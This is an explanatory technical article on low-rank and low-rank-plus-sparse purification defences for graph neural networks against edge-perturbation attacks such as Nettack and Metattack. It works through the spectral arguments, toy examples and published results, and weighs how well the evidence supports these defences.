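# Low-rank and low-rank plus sparse graph purification as a defence against structural attacks

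## What is a structural attack on a graph, and what does it mean to purify the graph?

Low-rank graph purification is a family of defences for graph neural networks (GNNs), machine-learning models that classify the members of a network partly from their neighbours' features. A structural attack adds or deletes links in the network, and changing just a few can make a GNN misclassify. Low-rank defences replace the received graph with a simpler one, assuming that a few broad patterns explain most of a real network and that false links fit those patterns badly. The best-known versions date from 2020, and later work has questioned both this assumption and how well the defences protect GNNs.

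The usual test problem is node classification on a citation graph, where each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the model must predict each paper's topic. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with 1 where two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere. Researchers normally ignore the direction of a citation, so $A$ is symmetric. Each node also has a feature vector, which typically records which words occur in the paper. The model receives all the nodes, features and edges but only a few of the topics. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic. Graph neural networks (GNNs) have since become the default model for relational data in general, according to Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, with uses from drug discovery to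 fraud detection.

### How the network uses a node's neighbours

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the standard GNN, and the one that most work on these defences tries to protect. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

Here $X$ holds one row of features per node, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are learned weight matrices. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each row of the output into class probabilities. The graph affects the output only through $\hat A$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the new degrees $\tilde d_i$, where $\tilde d_i$ is node $i$'s original number of edges plus one. The entry of $\hat A$ for linked nodes $i$ and $j$ is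 therefore $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, and multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with roughly the average of its own and its neighbours' features. With two layers, each node's output depends on nodes up to two edges away.

The averaging improves accuracy considerably. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that uses the features but ignores the graph. The averaging is also the weak point, as a small example shows.

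Suppose each paper has a single feature, a score that is positive for topic P and negative for topic Q. Paper $v$ scores 0.4 and its two neighbours score 0.6 and 0.5. If every paper has exactly two edges, all the weights are 1/3, and one round of averaging gives $v$ a value of 0.5. An attacker now links $v$ to a paper that scores −1. The new edge raises the degrees of both papers, so the weights change slightly, and the value for $v$ falls to 0.17. A second false neighbour that also scores −1 lowers it to −0.08, and $v$ now looks like a paper on Q, although its own score and its true edges have not changed.

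The false neighbour's share of the total weight in the sum for $v$ depends on the degree of $v$. After the first insertion, the share is about 23%, but it would have been about 4% if $v$ had started with twenty true neighbours.

### What the attacker may do

A structural attack is a small set of edge insertions or deletions chosen to cause misclassification. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of fraudsters who fake connections to several high-credit customers in order to slip past a credit-scoring system. The formal version, as Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, set it out, is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a perturbed matrix $A'$ that solves

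$$\max_{A'}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X),y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta,$$

where $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained model, $y$ holds the true classes and $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. The budget $\Delta$ is the number of edges that the attacker may flip, and the factor 2 is there because each undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix.

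The weights $\theta^*$ depend on whether the attack comes before or after training. In an evasion attack, the defender has already trained on the clean graph, so $\theta^*$ is fixed. In a poisoning attack, the defender trains on $A'$, so every candidate $A'$ produces a different model, and the attacker must solve an optimisation problem with the defender's training nested inside it. Poisoning is the more natural setting for a citation graph because the papers to be classified are already in the graph at training time.

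Attacks also differ in scope. A targeted (or local) attack aims at one node, usually with a budget of a few edges or one tied to the node's degree. A global attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set, with a budget set as a share of all edges. A direct attack changes the target's own edges, while an influencer attack changes only edges elsewhere and relies on the averaging between neighbours to carry the effect to the target. Attackers also differ in how much they know. In the common "gray-box" setting, they have the graph and the training labels but not the model, so they train a substitute, called a surrogate, and attack that. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the defence.

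### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), is one of two attacks used in nearly every evaluation of low-rank defences. It is a targeted attack whose surrogate model is a GCN without the ReLU. This surrogate is simple enough for the algorithm to compute exactly how much each possible edge flip would favour a wrong class for the target node. The algorithm considers only flips that keep the graph's degree distribution statistically close to the original, makes the best one, and repeats until its budget is used up.

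On the citation graph Cora-ML, Nettack cut the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. The number of changes allowed was the target's degree plus two, and these could include changes to features. Adding random edges to nodes of other classes left 61% of targets correctly classified, and Nettack's influencer version, which works through five of the target's neighbours, left 67%.

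*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, a global poisoning attack. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and differentiates through the entire training of a surrogate model to estimate how adding or removing an edge between each pair of nodes would change the trained model's error. It makes the change expected to increase the error most, retrains the surrogate and repeats.

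Changing 5% of the edges in this way raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. This increase looks small next to the Nettack figures, but it is an average over all unlabelled nodes. On the citation graph Citeseer, the same share of changes made the GCN worse than a classifier that ignores the graph. About 80% of the changes were insertions, mostly between nodes of different classes. This pattern alone does not explain the harm, because a baseline that used the true classes to insert random edges between classes and delete random edges within them only raised the error to 18.0%.

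A defender has to clean the graph before the model learns from it, because Metattack works by spoiling the training. Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, then tested the weights trained on each version of the graph on the other version. Weights trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one, while weights trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one.

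These early numbers depend heavily on which graphs and nodes were attacked. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven targeted attacks in more than 453,000 experiments. Nettack was still the strongest on graphs with homophily, where edges tend to join nodes of the same class, but it came second to last on graphs with heterophily, where edges tend to join different classes. Poisoning did somewhat more damage than evasion to undefended models. With a single change, Nettack's average success rate on the homophilic graphs rose from 27.8% to 32.5% when the model was retrained on the altered graph. High-degree nodes were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. The 2018 experiments had found such nodes almost as easy to break as the rest, but they allowed more changes for nodes with more edges. An attacker could make 102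 changes against a node with a hundred edges, compared with at most five in the 2026 benchmark.

### The four recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on low-rank defences comes from four small graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs. Polblogs is a network of links between US political blogs. It has no node features and is much denser than the others.

| Dataset | Classes | Whole graph: nodes / edges | Largest connected component: nodes / edges | Mean degree in the component |
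|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 2,708 / 5,429 | 2,485 / 5,069 | 4.1 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 3,327 / 4,732 | 2,110 / 3,668 | 3.5 |
| Polblogs | 2 | – | 1,222 / 16,714 | 27.4 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 19,717 / 44,338 | 19,717 / 44,338 | 4.5 |

The whole-graph counts come from Kipf and Welling. Studies of attacks generally keep only the largest connected component, and the counts for it come from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*. Papers differ slightly on the edge totals. Cora-ML, which the two attack papers used, is a different graph from Cora, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. A 5% budget on Cora is about 253 edges, and a typical node in Cora has four edges.

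### Singular values, rank and two norms

Low-rank defences work on $A$ as a matrix, and the tool they share is the singular value decomposition (SVD). Any real matrix can be written as a sum

$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which the $u_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the $v_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, and the rank of $A$ is the number of them that are not zero. Each term is a simple pattern spread over the whole matrix, and $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The terms with large singular values are the leading components and the rest are the trailing ones, which papers in this field often call the "high-rank" part.

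Truncated SVD keeps only the first $r$ terms. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that the result, $A_r$, is the closest matrix to the input among those of rank at most $r$, where distance is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The error is $\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \dots}$. If the input is already poisoned, $A_r$ is the best rank-$r$ approximation of the poisoned graph, and the theorem does not guarantee that $A_r$ is closer to the clean graph than the poisoned graph is.

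The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Ax = \lambda x$ has a non-zero solution $x$. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. An adjacency matrix has zeros on the diagonal because no node links to itself, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and any graph with at least one edge has both positive and negative eigenvalues. For example, a star, in which one hub is joined to $k$ other nodes, has eigenvalues $\sqrt{k}$ and $-\sqrt{k}$, and the rest are zero. Truncated SVD ranks these two equally because they have the same absolute value, and it keeps both at $r = 2$. A method that ranked eigenvalues by their signed value and kept only the largest would drop $-\sqrt{k}$.

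The adjacency matrix of a triangle, three nodes all linked to each other, has eigenvalues 2, −1 and −1, so its singular values are 2, 1 and 1 and its rank is 3. Truncating it to rank 1 gives a matrix with 2/3 in all nine positions. The edges are now fractional, and each node has a link to itself. The truncation lowers the rank but increases the number of non-zero entries from six to nine.

Some defences therefore ask for a matrix that is both low-rank and sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Rank and the number of non-zero entries are awkward to minimise directly, because both move in jumps and give an optimiser no slope to follow. Two smoother quantities stand in for them:

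$$\|S\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i \quad \text{(nuclear norm)}, \qquad \|S\|_1 = \sum_{i,j} |S_{ij}| \quad (\ell_1 \text{ norm}).$$

For the triangle's adjacency matrix, the nuclear norm is 4 and the $\ell_1$ norm is 6. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) gives a reason to use the nuclear norm in place of the rank. Among matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the nuclear norm is the convex envelope of the rank, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. Similarly, the $\ell_1$ norm is the convex envelope of the number of non-zero entries among matrices with no entry larger than 1 in size.

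### Purification among the defences

A defender receives $A'$ and has no copy of the clean $A$. Purifying the graph means computing a new matrix $S$ from $A'$, before or during training, and giving the GNN $S$ instead of $A'$. $S$ may have fractional entries, so it need not be a graph in the strict sense. The usual measure of success is the GNN's accuracy rather than the number of false edges removed. A purifier should at least beat the simplest alternative, which is to discard the graph. When Jin, Ma and colleagues used Metattack to change 25% of Cora's edges, an undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 47.5%, while the same network with no graph reached 62.1%.

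Purification is one of three broad strategies in Mujkanovic and colleagues' taxonomy of 49 published defences. The other two change the training, for instance by randomly blanking out features so that the model learns to make stable predictions, or the architecture, for instance by giving less weight to neighbours with dissimilar features each time the network averages. Some purification methods work without class labels, such as GCN-SVD, which trains a GCN on a truncated SVD of the received graph, and a filter that deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common. Pro-GNN uses the labels because it learns a low-rank, sparse graph together with the classifier's weights.

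## Why would an attack show up in the small singular values?

Two papers from 2020 popularized the idea that an attacker's edges mostly disturb the components with small singular values. Each gave a short argument and a few plots to support it.

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) introduced GCN-SVD in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*. They noted that Nettack changes edges around one target, while a community in the graph may involve hundreds of nodes. A pattern confined to so few rows and columns should have a small singular value. The idea had a precedent in image recognition, where adversarial noise tends to sit in fine detail that people cannot see. JPEG compression removes much of this noise by discarding fine detail.

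To check the intuition, they plotted the singular values of the adjacency matrix before and after one Nettack attack on one target. The two curves nearly coincide for the large singular values and separate among the small ones. They saw the same pattern with further attacks and in the matrix of node features. The adjacency result is for the plain matrix $A$, before the GCN adds self-loops and normalises it. The plot is semi-logarithmic, so if the singular values are on the logarithmic axis, as is usual, it can hide changes in the large ones. A change of 0.1 would be invisible on a value of 10 but very visible on a value of 0.1.

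### The size of an attack on one node

The footprint of a targeted attack can be worked out exactly. Suppose the attacker adds $k$ edges at node $v$. Let $e_v$ be the vector with 1 in position $v$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $s$ be the vector with 1 at each of the $k$ new neighbours. The adjacency matrix changes by

$$\delta A = e_v s^{\top} + s\, e_v^{\top}.$$

Every column of this matrix is a multiple of $e_v$ or $s$, or zero, so its rank is 2. The vectors $e_v$ and $s$ are perpendicular, because a node is not its own new neighbour, and $s$ has length $\sqrt{k}$. Squaring the matrix gives

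$$(\delta A)^2 = k\, e_v e_v^{\top} + s s^{\top}.$$

The matrix $(\delta A)^2$ multiplies both $e_v$ and $s$ by $k$ and sends every vector perpendicular to both to zero. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its square, so $\delta A$ has exactly two non-zero singular values, both equal to $\sqrt{k}$. The added edges form a star with $v as its hub. Deleting an edge instead of adding one changes the corresponding entry of $s$ from 1 to −1, which leaves the singular values the same.

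Nettack's usual budget allows six changes to a node with four edges. The singular values of $k$ such changes are $\sqrt{k}$, so here they are about 2.4, and for a node with a hundred edges they are about 10.1. Entezari and colleagues argue that truncation removes the attack if $\sqrt{k}$ is below $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value that the truncation keeps.

That last step is a rule of thumb, because the defender can truncate only the sum $A + \delta A$, and any part of $\delta A$ that lines up with the leading singular vectors survives. Weyl's inequality does guarantee that each singular value of the attacked matrix differs from its clean counterpart by at most $\sqrt{k}$.

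The $\sqrt{k}$ figure comes from research on fraud. Shah, Beutel and colleagues (2014), in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, wanted to catch fake links with a truncated decomposition, but attacks with singular values below the cut-off escaped detection. Entezari and colleagues used the same effect as a defence, since edges that the truncation removes cannot mislead a GNN trained on the truncated graph.

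Entezari and colleagues call Nettack a "high-rank attack", which refers only to where the change lands, among the components with the smallest singular values. The name is misleading because the change itself has rank 2.

### Edges between communities

A global attack such as Metattack changes hundreds of edges all over the graph, so the argument that an attack has a small footprint does not apply. Jin and colleagues, who designed Pro-GNN, gave a different reason. People or papers form communities, and a few factors explain most of who links to whom, so the adjacency matrix is close to low-rank. Attackers prefer to add edges between communities because those harm a GCN most. Such edges break the pattern, which should raise the rank.

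The mechanism is visible in a toy graph with two separate groups of five nodes, where each node is linked to every node in its own group, including itself. The adjacency matrix consists of two 5 × 5 blocks of ones, so its rank is 2 and its non-zero eigenvalues are both 5. Adding one false edge between the groups raises the rank to 4 and changes the non-zero eigenvalues to 5.24, 4.83, −0.83 and 0.76.

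The false edge on its own has two singular values of 1. Most of it appears in the two new eigenvalues, which truncation to rank 2 would discard. The two leading eigenvalues move by only about 0.2, because the leading vectors spread their weight evenly over groups of five. In groups of a hundred, the leading eigenvalues would move by about 0.01, and the new ones would be close to 0.99 and −0.99.

The rank rises when a change is an isolated exception to the block pattern, whether or not the change is an attack. Deleting a true edge inside one of the original groups also raises the rank from 2 to 4, with nonzero eigenvalues 5, 4.65, 1 and −0.65. Adding all 25 possible false edges between the two groups lowers the rank to 1, because the whole graph becomes a single block.

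The self-loops matter too. Without them, every eigenvalue of the toy graph drops by 1, so the clean graph has eigenvalues of 4 (twice) and −1 (eight times), and its rank is already 10, the maximum. The rank is therefore no longer informative, although the two large eigenvalues still stand apart from the rest.

Jin and colleagues made three measurements on the adjacency matrices of graphs attacked with Metattack:

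- The singular values grew.
- The rank rose quickly as the attack got stronger.
- Removing the adversarial edges from the poisoned graph lowered the rank faster than removing normal edges.

The singular values grow partly because Metattack mostly inserts edges. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the sum of its squared entries, which for an adjacency matrix is twice the number of edges. Each new edge therefore increases that total by exactly 2, whether or not an attacker added it. The third measurement is the most useful for a defender because it compares false edges with true ones in the same graph.

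In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the first measurement. They added up the singular values within a chosen range and found that the sum rose with the strength of Metattack on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer. On Cora and Citeseer, they found a similar upward shift under PRBCD and LRBCD, two newer gradient-based attacks that consider a random block of possible edges at a time. These results again concern the plain adjacency matrix.

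Liu and colleagues also used the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, which limits how far the whole list of singular values can move. For $\Delta$ flipped edges in an undirected graph it gives

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma_i(A+\delta A)-\sigma_i(A)\big)^2 \le \|\delta A\|_F^2 = 2\Delta.$$

For a 5% budget on Cora, the root-mean-square shift in the singular values is therefore at most 0.45. The bound does not determine how the shift is divided between large and small singular values.

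### The robust interval

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) tried to explain these observations with a theorem in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They studied a different matrix, the normalised adjacency matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. It equals the identity minus the symmetric normalised Laplacian and is close to the matrix that a GCN uses. Its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Components with positive eigenvalues are called low-frequency because their values tend to be similar at linked nodes, and those with negative eigenvalues are called high-frequency.

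Suppose the attacker inserts an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the normalised matrix has a vector $x$ with $Ax = \lambda Dx$, which can be scaled so that $x^{\top}Dx = 1$. To a first approximation, the eigenvalue changes by

$$\Delta\lambda \approx 2x_u x_v - \lambda\,(x_u^2 + x_v^2),$$

and deleting an edge reverses the sign. As the derivation in the paper's appendix makes clear, the first term comes from the new edge and the second from the higher degrees of its two ends.

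For a low-frequency component with $\lambda = 0.9$, if $x$ is 0.1 at both nodes, the two terms almost cancel and the eigenvalue rises by 0.002. If $x$ is 0.1 at one node and −0.1 at the other, the eigenvalue falls by 0.038, a change 19 times as large. A component that separates two communities typically has opposite signs in them. An edge between those communities therefore disturbs it most, and according to Jin and colleagues, attackers also prefer such edges.

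The main theorem compares a low-frequency component $b$ with a high-frequency component $a$. Write $c_b = x_{bu}^2 + x_{bv}^2$ and $d_b = 2x_{bu}x_{bv}$, where $x_{bu}$ is the value of component $b$ at node $u$. The low-frequency eigenvalue moves less than the high-frequency one if $\lambda_b$ lies between 0 and 1 and

$$\left|\lambda_b - \frac{d_b}{c_b}\right| < \frac{|\Delta\lambda_a|}{c_b}.$$

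This range is the robust interval, and low-frequency components outside it lack this protection. The condition comes from rearranging the formula for $\Delta\lambda$. It depends on which edge the attacker changes, so a defender cannot compute it in advance.

The theorem has a serious gap because it assumes that the matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors with no negative entries. Two non-negative vectors can be perpendicular only if no position is non-zero in both. If there are $n$ such vectors in $n$ dimensions, each must be non-zero at only one node, so the matrix is diagonal and the graph has no edges. The formula for $\Delta\lambda$ holds without this assumption, but the proof uses it to determine the sign of $\Delta\lambda_a$. The assumption also excludes the opposite-sign case, where low-frequency components are most exposed.

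Chang and colleagues checked the interval numerically on five datasets, using one-edge attacks on 40 target nodes. About 40% of the lowest-frequency quarter of the components fell inside it, so their criterion gave no guarantee for most of the components that a low-pass defence would keep.

The theorem also doesn't quite address GCN-SVD, although Chang and colleagues present it as a correction to that method. The theorem compares positive eigenvalues with negative ones, whereas truncated SVD on the normalised matrix would keep eigenvalues near −1 as well as those near 1 and drop the ones near zero. After normalisation, adding the false edge changes the toy graph's eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 1, 0.94, −0.14 and 0.13. The small eigenvalues still change more than the large ones, but the contrast is weaker than in the plain adjacency matrix.

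The practical result of this work is GCN-LFR (low-frequency based regularisation), which changes the training but not the poisoned graph. A second network shares the GCN's weights but receives only the low-frequency eigenvectors of the poisoned graph, each multiplied by a learned number. These learned numbers replace the interval, which cannot be computed. Each pass through the data reduces the error of one of the two networks, chosen at random, and only the original GCN makes the final predictions.

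When Nettack changed one edge per target on Cora, an undefended GCN classified 35% of the targets correctly, GCN-SVD 70% and GCN-LFR 80%. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD classified 82.5% correctly and GCN-LFR 77.5%. Each dataset had only 40 targets, so a difference of ten percentage points is four nodes. Under a global attack, a version of GCN-LFR that used the eigenvalues in place of the learned numbers did worse than an undefended GCN on all five datasets, which suggests that restricting a network to low frequencies gives little protection by itself.

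### Would random edges do the same?

Later papers have often treated the 2020 observations as settled. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) cites them as showing that attacks mainly affect the small singular values and so increase the rank. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, still describe GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN and the analysis by Chang and colleagues as exploiting the "spectral concentration of clean graphs". But the 2020 measurements lack an obvious control, which is adding the same number of edges at random to see whether the spectrum changes in the same way.

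Random edge insertions should also raise the rank, by the community argument, because most of them connect different communities. In a graph with seven topics of equal size, a random pair of nodes belongs to different topics about six times in seven.

When an attack changes edges at only one node, $\delta A$ has one positive eigenvalue, one negative eigenvalue and otherwise zeros, so adding it can raise the rank by at most 2. If the eigenvalues are sorted from largest to most negative, each one must also stay between its old neighbours in the list. For example, the tenth eigenvalue after the attack must lie between the ninth and the eleventh from before it. These limits hold for any $k$ edges at one node, however the attacker picked them, so they would also apply to a before-and-after plot for random edges at the same target. Two nearly matching curves are therefore weak evidence of anything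 specific to Nettack.

Neither Entezari and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include randomly added edges as a control in their plots. Jin and colleagues added random edges to their graphs, but only to measure accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues published spectra that also lack this control, and these suggest that effective attacks on an undefended GCN may lie in the leading part of the spectrum rather than among the small singular values. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares random edges with those of Metattack and Nettack, but only on graph measures such as degree, clustering and centrality.

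Levie and others (2019), whom Chang and colleagues cite in passing, observed that filters that keep low frequencies seemed more stable than filters that keep high ones when edges were added or removed at random. This is the nearest thing to a control. If it holds generally, the small singular values respond to any scattered change, including an attack.

Truncation could still help in that case, because it would remove scattered false edges along with other scattered edges. But real graphs contain many true edges of the same kind. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that 26% of the edges in Citeseer join papers on different topics. That is about 970 true edges, while an attacker with a 5% budget can add at most 183 false ones.

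## How does truncated SVD clean a graph, and how well does it work?

GCN-SVD, the defence of Entezari and colleagues, adds one preprocessing step to an ordinary GCN. The defender starts with a possibly poisoned adjacency matrix $A'$, a possibly poisoned feature matrix $X'$ and a chosen rank $r$, and then:

1. computes the SVD of each matrix;
2. keeps the $r$ largest singular values of each, with their vectors, and drops the rest;
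3. multiplies the remaining pieces back together to get $A'_r$ and $X'_r$;
4. trains a new GCN on $A'_r$ and $X'_r$ in place of the originals.

The only setting is $r$, and the experiments used the same value for both matrices.

As Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the method, the GCN adds self-loops and normalises after truncation. Every node therefore gets a link of weight 1 to itself, whatever truncation has done to the rest of its row. If truncation nearly empties the row, the GCN classifies the node mostly from its own features, and false neighbours have little influence. This can protect a node from an attack even though it has also lost its true neighbours.

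The rebuilt matrix is dense. The version of Citeseer in the 2020 experiments has 3,757 edges, which fill 7,514 positions in the adjacency matrix, while all 4.5 million entries of $A'_r$ can be non-zero. The decomposition also requires a lot of computation. *GUARD* (2022), which introduces a competing defence, states that it typically takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, so doubling the number of nodes multiplies the work by eight.

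### Choosing the rank

Entezari and colleagues want $\sigma_r$ to exceed the largest singular value of the attack, which is $\sqrt{d+2}$ when Nettack uses its usual budget on the edges of a target with $d$ edges. This is equivalent to $d < \sigma_r^2 - 2$. If $\sigma_r$ were 5, for example, the condition would hold for targets with up to 22 edges.

Nodes with more edges than this remain exposed, so the defender picks $r$ to make such nodes rare. Dropping the 2, the condition is

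$$\Pr(D \ge \sigma_r^2) < \tau,$$

where $D$ is the degree of a randomly chosen node and $\tau$ is a small threshold. To estimate the probability, Entezari and colleagues assume that degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. They fit the exponent with a standard approximation,

$$\alpha \approx 1 + N\left[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1},$$

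where the sum runs over the $N$ nodes with degree at least $d_{\min}$, and then add up the shares from $\sigma_r^2$ to the largest degree in the graph. At $r = 10$ the probability comes to 0.13% on Citeseer, 0.19% on Cora-ML and 0.37% on Polblogs.

The rule gives only an upper limit on $r$. Singular values fall as $r$ grows, so if $r = 10$ satisfies the rule, every smaller rank does too, including $r = 1$. The rule does not account for the true edges that a small rank destroys. Entezari and colleagues tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 and found that 10 worked best on all three graphs. A real defender could not choose a rank this way, because measuring accuracy under attack requires knowing the targets and their true classes.

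### Why the singular values do not merge

The rule has a deeper problem, which is that it treats the singular values of $A + \delta A$ as if they were those of $A$ and $\delta A$ combined into one list. This is correct when the attack forms a separate piece of the graph. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox*, the source of the $\sqrt{d+2}$ figure, relies on this separation because it analyses a block of fake accounts and their customers in isolation. Nettack attaches its edges to nodes that already have other edges, so the argument does not carry over.

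In the previous section's toy graph, which has two groups of five nodes, suppose the false edge joins node $a$ in the first group to node $b$ in the second. Merging the lists would give singular values of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and truncation to rank 2 would delete the false edge. But the actual values are 5.24, 4.83, 0.83 and 0.76.

The attack also changes the singular vectors. On the clean graph, the two leading vectors can be chosen so that their entries all have size 0.32 at the ten nodes. After the attack, the first vector's entries have size 0.37 at $a$ and $b$ and 0.30 elsewhere, while the second's have size 0.27 at $a$ and $b$ and 0.33 elsewhere. The components that the defender keeps now contain part of the false edge. This is normal for an SVD. In *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition*, Vu, Chunikhina and Raich (2020) note that singular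 vectors are extremely sensitive to small changes when their singular values lie close together, although the singular values themselves are stable.

Truncating the attacked toy graph to rank 2 gives these weights:

| Pair of nodes | Number of pairs | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ (the false edge) | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| $a$ or $b$ with a member of its own group | 8 | 1 | 1.01 |
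| Other pairs inside a group | 12 | 1 | 0.99 |
| $a$ or $b$ with the other members of the opposite group | 8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Other pairs across the groups | 16 | 0 | −0.04 |

(GCN-SVD would truncate the graph without its self-loops. The false edge then keeps 0.31 and the true edges about 0.8, so the proportions are much the same.)

Truncation removes almost two-thirds of the false edge's weight and leaves the true edges nearly intact, but it spreads the lost weight over new links between $a$ and the rest of $b$'s group. Node $a$ now has a link of 0.37 to $b$ and links of 0.16 to each of $b$'s four companions. These add up to 1.00, the false edge's weight before cleaning. If all the members of a group have the same features, one round of averaging mixes about as much of the opposite group's features into $a$ as it did before. The weight left on the false edge is therefore a poor measure of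 how much protection truncation gives.

Suppose the graph also contains two nodes that, apart from their self-loops, are linked only to each other, by a genuine edge. Because the pair is disconnected from the rest of the graph, its singular values, 2 and 0, are simply added to the graph's list. Both are below 4.83, so truncation to rank 2 erases the pair completely. The same would happen to a separate group of four fully linked nodes, whose largest singular value is 4. Truncation favours whatever resembles the largest patterns in the graph, and a false edge between two big groups resembles them more than a true edge in a tiny group does.

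The same tendency can help against deletions. If the attacker removes a true edge inside one of the original groups, truncation to rank 2 restores it with a weight of 0.72, because the rest of the group still fits the block pattern.

### How much of a false edge survives

If the clean matrix $A$ has rank exactly $r$, a short formula gives the surviving weight to a first approximation. Let $P = \sum_{i \le r} u_i u_i^{\top}$ be the projection onto the leading $r$ singular vectors of $A$. Its diagonal entry $P_{ii}$, the leverage of node $i$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well those vectors can represent a change at that node.

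Vu and colleagues proved a general expansion for truncated SVD. For a symmetric matrix it becomes

$$(A+\delta A)_r \approx A + \delta A - (I-P)\,\delta A\,(I-P).$$

To first order, truncation removes only the part of the change $\delta A$ that lies outside the spans of both the leading left and the leading right singular vectors. This approximation requires the largest singular value of $\delta A$ to be less than $\sigma_r/2$. Its error is at most proportional to the squared size of $\delta A$ divided by $\sigma_r$.

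Inserting one edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ puts a 1 in positions $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$ of $\delta A$. At position $(i,j)$, the last term of the expansion is then

$$(1-P_{ii})(1-P_{jj}) + P_{ij}^2.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives the weight that the false edge keeps:

$$w_{ij} = P_{ii} + P_{jj} - P_{ii}P_{jj} - P_{ij}^2.$$

In the toy graph every node has leverage $1/5$, and $P_{ij}$ is zero for nodes in different groups. The formula gives $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.04 = 0.36$, and the exact value is 0.37. The expansion also gives 0.16 and −0.04 for the new links across the groups, which match the exact weights to two decimal places.

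It also explains why the total weight from $a$ to the opposite group did not fall. The factor $I-P$ maps any combination of the leading components to zero, so the truncated matrix acts on such a vector just as the attacked matrix does. Features that are constant within each group are such combinations. Truncation can block false information only to the extent that the leading components fail to represent it.

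On a real graph, the top $r$ singular vectors capture very little of a typical node. The nodes' leverages sum to $r$, so the average is $r/n$, which is about 0.005 for $r = 10$ on Citeseer. By the formula, a false edge between two average nodes keeps at most 1% of its weight, or up to 5% at $r = 50$. This is the best argument for using GCN-SVD against an attacker who ignores leverage when choosing edges.

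Leverage can be very uneven, though. A star graph has rank 2, and its hub has leverage 1. If an attacker connects an outside node to the hub, the graph becomes a larger star that still has rank 2, so truncation to rank 2 leaves the false edge at full weight. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed that the leading vectors of the adjacency matrix usually have only a few large entries, so a small number of nodes have much of the leverage. They score an edge by the simpler average $(P_{ii}+P_{jj})/2$, which gives 0.20 in the toy graph, and their later attack on GCN-SVD uses this score to pick edges that will survive truncation.

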